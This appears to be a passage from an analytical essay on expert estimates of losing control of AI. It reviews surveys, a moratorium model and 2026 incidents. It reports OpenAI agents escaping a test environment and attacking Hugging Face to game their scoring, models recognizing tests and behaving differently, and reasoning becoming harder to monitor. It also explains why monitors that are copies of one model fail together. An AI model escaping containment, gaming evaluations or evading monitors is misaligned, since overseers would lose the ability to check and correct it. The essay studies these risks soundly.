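Losing control is only one way that advances in AI could cause extinction, so the chance of extinction that way can't be higher than the total chance of extinction from AI. Yet researchers gave higher figures when the question mentioned control. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the wording seems to have affected the answers. Grace and colleagues warn that such effects make even the combined answers an unreliable guide. They cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of the risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how they were asked.

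AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, repeated it in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, reports that about 10% of the 19,874 people invited replied and the analysis covered 1,580 of them. Across the three questions about extinction, the researchers' mean estimate was 18%. Half gave at least 10%, and a quarter gave at least 25%.

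The median answer to the broadest question doubled from 5% to 10%, but opinion may have changed much less than that suggests. People tend to answer in round numbers, and 47% had already answered 10% or more in 2023, so an increase of a few percentage points in that share was enough to double the median. The researchers also answered long before the incidents of 2026, and the sample probably includes too few people from the leading companies, which now publish less.

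Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized how an earlier round of AI Impacts' survey framed its question about extinction. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace replies that people underestimate how robust the survey's methods are because of misunderstandings. Her team paid participants and gave few hints about the subject in the invitation, and only about 10% of the 2023 participants said they had thought extensively about the social impact of smarter-than-human AI. This makes it less likely that worried researchers dominated the sample, but it doesn't answer the objection about wording, which the survey's own results support.

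Professional forecasters are much less worried. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which 88 "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction, gave a median chance of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The study also surveyed 59 experts on AI, nuclear and biological risks, and the AI specialists among them gave a median of 3%. It asked only about extinction, so it didn't count futures in which people survive but permanently lose power to AI. Superforecasters may be better at judging probabilities, but they earned their records by predicting events that happen often enough to check.

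### What people inside the companies say

Some people who work on AI safety give far higher figures. Evan Hubinger, as mentioned earlier, put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called 10% over the same period "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it" (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he considers "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*).

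*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about 50% and gives no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Spread evenly over time, a 10% risk over a decade is about 1% a year, while 70% over three years is about 33% a year. Hubinger and Williams therefore disagree much more than 10% and 70% suggest, unless Hubinger's "more than 10%" means far more than 10% or he expects governments to act.

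Nanda and Irving gave their estimates in a series of interviews by Palisade Research, a nonprofit. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on a Czech technology site, notes that Palisade found interviewees through its own contacts and that people from safety teams are overrepresented. Palisade had recorded 22 interviews and published 12. The interviews show that some well-informed people are very worried, but not how common their view is inside the companies.

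### Why most of these figures are not control estimates

A control estimate, as defined at the start, depends on who builds the system and how carefully, but none of the survey questions specifies either. Most also include disasters that could happen while developers were fully in control, such as an attack with an AI-designed virus.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows how much the causes of a catastrophe can vary. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. They gave 18 of them a more than 10% chance of leading to a catastrophe by 2030 if present trends continue. But the study's examples of a catastrophe include a financial loss of over $100 billion, which is far from extinction. The experts rated false information and the concentration of power among the most serious risks, and competition itself among the five most severe. The rating for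 competition matters to the case against racing, but it isn't a probability of losing control.

In an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers, 38% named malicious use as the main danger of the next ten years, and 28% named economic and political effects. Both ranked above misalignment (Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*). The sample is small, and the cybersecurity publication that ran the poll isn't a research institute. Still, anyone who treats all of researchers' worry about AI as worry about losing control will probably underestimate the chance of keeping AI under control.

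Readers can also make the opposite mistake and underestimate the risk of a race. Suppose a researcher answers 10% to the question about human inability to control AI. She thinks there is an 80% chance that anyone will build a superintelligence, and that half of all losses of control would end in extinction or permanent disempowerment. Her answer then implies a 25% chance of losing control if someone builds one. If she thinks the superintelligence is equally likely to come from a race or a careful project, and puts the risk from a careful project at 5%, her estimate for a race must be 45%.

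A second researcher also answers 10%, but he is certain that superintelligence is coming, thinks every loss of control would be catastrophic, and believes 90% of the danger comes from systems built decades after the first. He therefore puts the risk from the first system at only 1%. If the break-even risk is 10%, as in the earlier example, the first researcher should favor a mutual pause and the second a race, even though they gave the same survey answer.

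Williams's figure most resembles an estimate of the chance of keeping control in a race, because he states his assumptions about regulation and pace, but it covers the whole industry and counts only extinction. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano addresses control directly but gives no number. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

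### Where the 15% in the moratorium model comes from

Roussel and colleagues call the 15% risk in their model an evidence-based estimate. Besides the 5% median for extinction, they cite in a footnote the finding that 38% to 51% of researchers gave very bad outcomes at least a 10% chance, and an older survey that put the chance of "bad or extremely bad" outcomes at 31%. They don't calculate 15% from these figures, and they acknowledge that the studies involve a lot of uncertainty.

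The figures measure different things. The 38% to 51% is the share of people who put the probability of disaster at 10% or more, not the probability itself. If exactly half of a group answers 10% or more, that shows only that the group's median answer is about 10%. The 31% includes outcomes that are bad but not disastrous. The best support for 15%, which the footnote omits, is that the mean answers to the three extinction questions in 2023 ranged from 14% to 19%.

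Even a perfect survey average would be the wrong input for the model, because it combines futures with and without a race. Suppose the researchers who averaged 15% thought a race and a pause equally likely and assumed no risk from a pause, as in the model. Their risk for a race would then be 30%. At that risk, under the formulas by Roussel and colleagues, mutual restraint becomes stable when the harm from a catastrophe reaches 0.6 times the value of a safe win, down from 1.6 times at 15%. If the researchers were instead thinking mostly of misuse, the right figure for losing control could be 5%, and the threshold would rise to 2.9 times. We can't tell from the surveys which of these figures is closest.

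### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious known failure of control in 2026 was the July attack on Hugging Face. During a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The OpenAI researchers running the test didn't know, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. Other AI companies soon disclosed similar incidents.

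OpenAI invited two outside organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had taken part in the attack. SMARTmania reports that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them so they could beat it.

An optimist can point out that the agents were pursuing a better score, not power. OpenAI can close the gaps in its testing procedures. The agents also did not conceal their actions well enough to stop investigators from reconstructing much of what had happened. The failure was temporary, so it did not meet the definition of loss of control given at the start.

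A pessimist can answer, with Bengio, that almost any goal can make a system dangerous, and a high test score is a very modest goal. Rendall and colleagues cite the incident as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules meant to constrain them when doing so helps them earn a reward. More than half of the agents joined in, so the cause wasn't a rare fault in one or two of them.

The gaps in OpenAI's procedures give little support to the optimist's case, because a control estimate has to cover the mistakes a real developer would make, including those made in a hurry. If one of the leading companies failed to notice a large attack by its own agents, it might also fail to notice the early signs of a more serious escape. But OpenAI now knows about this kind of failure, so it is probably less likely to repeat the mistake than it was in June.

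Aschenbrenner's plan relies on AI systems to monitor one another, and the way the agents worked together also makes it harder to assume that monitors would act independently. If five monitors each have a 50% chance of catching a dangerous action and they fail independently, all five will miss it about 3% of the time. If they are copies of one model and make the same decision, they will all miss it 50% of the time. The incident doesn't show that monitors would cooperate with the systems they watch.

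*Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (Business Standard, 2026), by a scholar of international relations, concludes that recent cases of AI "going rogue" suggest that an unregulated industry threatens American security more than a surge in China's capabilities would. That comparison also depends on what China would do, which the incidents don't show, but they could still change the decision. Suppose a government thinks China has a 50% chance of building AGI if the United States holds back, and the incidents lead the government to raise its estimate of each country's risk of losing control from 10% to 30%. By the earlier formula, holding back becomes better once losing control is 2.3 times as bad as Chinese domination, instead of nine times.

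### Safer models that are harder to check

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. According to Insider.gr, Michael Deng of Bloomberg Economics notes that OpenAI considers the model safer than earlier ones, but that it may be less transparent. OpenAI found the model's reasoning harder to monitor.

Both findings can be true, and together they could leave developers worse off. For example, an older model might do something dangerous in two of every 1,000 tasks, with monitors catching 90% of these cases, while a newer model does so in one of every 1,000, with monitors catching 60%. The newer model would be dangerous half as often, but monitors would miss twice as many dangerous actions, 0.4 per 1,000 tasks instead of 0.2.

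Reading a model's reasoning is also one of the methods Aschenbrenner expected to help during the transition to superhuman systems. If it becomes less useful as models improve, developers will have to replace it sooner than he hoped. Many researchers expected this difficulty. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 61% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that users could learn the true reasons for an AI system's choices by 2028, while 20% thought it likely or very likely.

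Rendall and colleagues cite work, including OpenAI's own report on Astra, which found that leading models often recognize tests and sometimes change their behavior as a result. This makes a good test result weaker evidence than it looks.

For example, suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model is unsafe, and a safe model would pass the developer's test 95% of the time. If an unsafe model can't recognize the test and passes only 20% of the time, a pass cuts the chance that the model is unsafe to about 8%. But if an unsafe model recognizes the test and passes 90% of the time, a pass cuts that chance only to about 29%.

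The Wall Street Journal reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests. An optimist would say that the tests worked and led OpenAI to give up a valuable product. A pessimist would say that the newer model was harder to keep within its limits, and that the tests can't catch a model that hides what it would do. The decision shows that competition doesn't always override safety, at least when the problem is visible.

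### Using AI to make AI safer

The most encouraging results come from Anthropic, which reported in August 2026 that automated AI researchers had mitigated all ten of their target failures. If AI systems can do this work well, as Aschenbrenner's plan requires, control methods might improve as fast as models.

Ten successes out of ten are not conclusive, because a method that failed a quarter of the time would still succeed in all ten cases about 6% of the time. The failures were also known in advance, and fixing a known fault is easier than finding one that a capable system is hiding. Mitigating a fault also does not necessarily remove it. A pessimist might add that the work is most reassuring while people can still check it, and that the stage of the plan that worries Aschenbrenner most comes after that.

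Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report released with the model in September, rated the risk from misalignment as "low". An optimist would say this shows that a company can make a leading model more capable and still keep the risk down. But a developer can call the risk low either because it has good evidence that the model's goals are sound or because the model couldn't do much damage if they weren't. Only the first reason would still apply to a superintelligence. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in a low rating, although its staff have been unusually open about their fears.

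### From present systems to superintelligence

All of this evidence comes from systems that people can still correct. When developers find a fault, they change the training or the safeguards and try again. The dispute is about how far this evidence applies to systems whose work people can no longer judge.

Suppose developers keep ten successive models under control. If the eleventh poses the same sort of problem, a standard rule of thumb for repeated trials gives them an 11 in 12 chance, or 92%, of controlling it too. But if the eleventh is the first model whose work nobody can check, the earlier successes are much weaker evidence that they can control it.

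Failures to control current models don't necessarily predict failures with more capable ones either. A more capable model might understand its developers' intentions better and make fewer careless mistakes, and researchers can study present failures. Still, early failures are somewhat stronger evidence than early successes. Controlling a system less capable than its overseers should be easier, so failing at it is a bad sign, while both sides would expect success.

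Alignment researchers have recently disagreed about this, though none of those quoted here thinks the problem is solved. Nanda told Palisade that he would leave Google DeepMind if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the danger, so he evidently thinks research on present systems can help with later ones. Jan Leike, as mentioned earlier, similarly considers the problem solvable but unsolved. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Hubinger, who still works on alignment at Anthropic, told the public that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans".

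If Christiano is right about the very near term, that research has much less time to work. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, told Palisade that a superintelligence would have almost godlike power and that probably nobody would control it. Irving compares humanity's odds to a coin toss. He also thinks companies exaggerate how much competition traps them, and SMARTmania reports his view that they could simply stop on their own. In some of the models described earlier, unilateral restraint is the better choice at odds like his, provided a careful project still has some chance of finishing first.

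These researchers have seen much of the same evidence, so part of their disagreement must come from what they expect in situations the evidence doesn't cover. More results of the same kind may not bring them much closer to agreement.

### What should change each side's estimate

An observation can settle a disagreement only if the two sides expected different results. Both optimists and pessimists would expect a model to behave well in a test it recognizes as a test, so another such result should hardly change either side's view.

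A better test would imitate the situation that optimists and pessimists disagree about. Outside evaluators could hide flaws in work that is too difficult for the overseers to do themselves, and see whether the overseers find them with the help of weaker AI systems. Suppose a developer whose methods would work on AGI has a 90% chance of passing, and one whose methods would not has a 30% chance. A pass would raise an optimist's estimate of the chance of control from 80% to 92%, and a pessimist's from 20% to 43%. A failure would lower the optimist's estimate to 36% and the pessimist's to 3%.

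Pessimists should also become more hopeful if dangerous behavior keeps getting rarer as models improve, provided this happens in ordinary use, where models have no reason to think anyone is testing them. Another reason for hope would be if automated researchers found serious faults that people had missed, and people could then confirm that the faults were real and the repairs lasted. If a company paused for months because of a warning sign while a rival was close behind, that would be evidence about the developers, not just their methods.

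Optimists should lower their estimates of the chance of keeping AGI under control if monitoring gets worse with each generation of models and nothing replaces it, or if monitors turn out to miss the same things as the systems they watch. Another attack like the one on Hugging Face would be stronger evidence against control than the first if it happened after OpenAI had closed the gaps in its procedures, because those gaps could no longer explain it.
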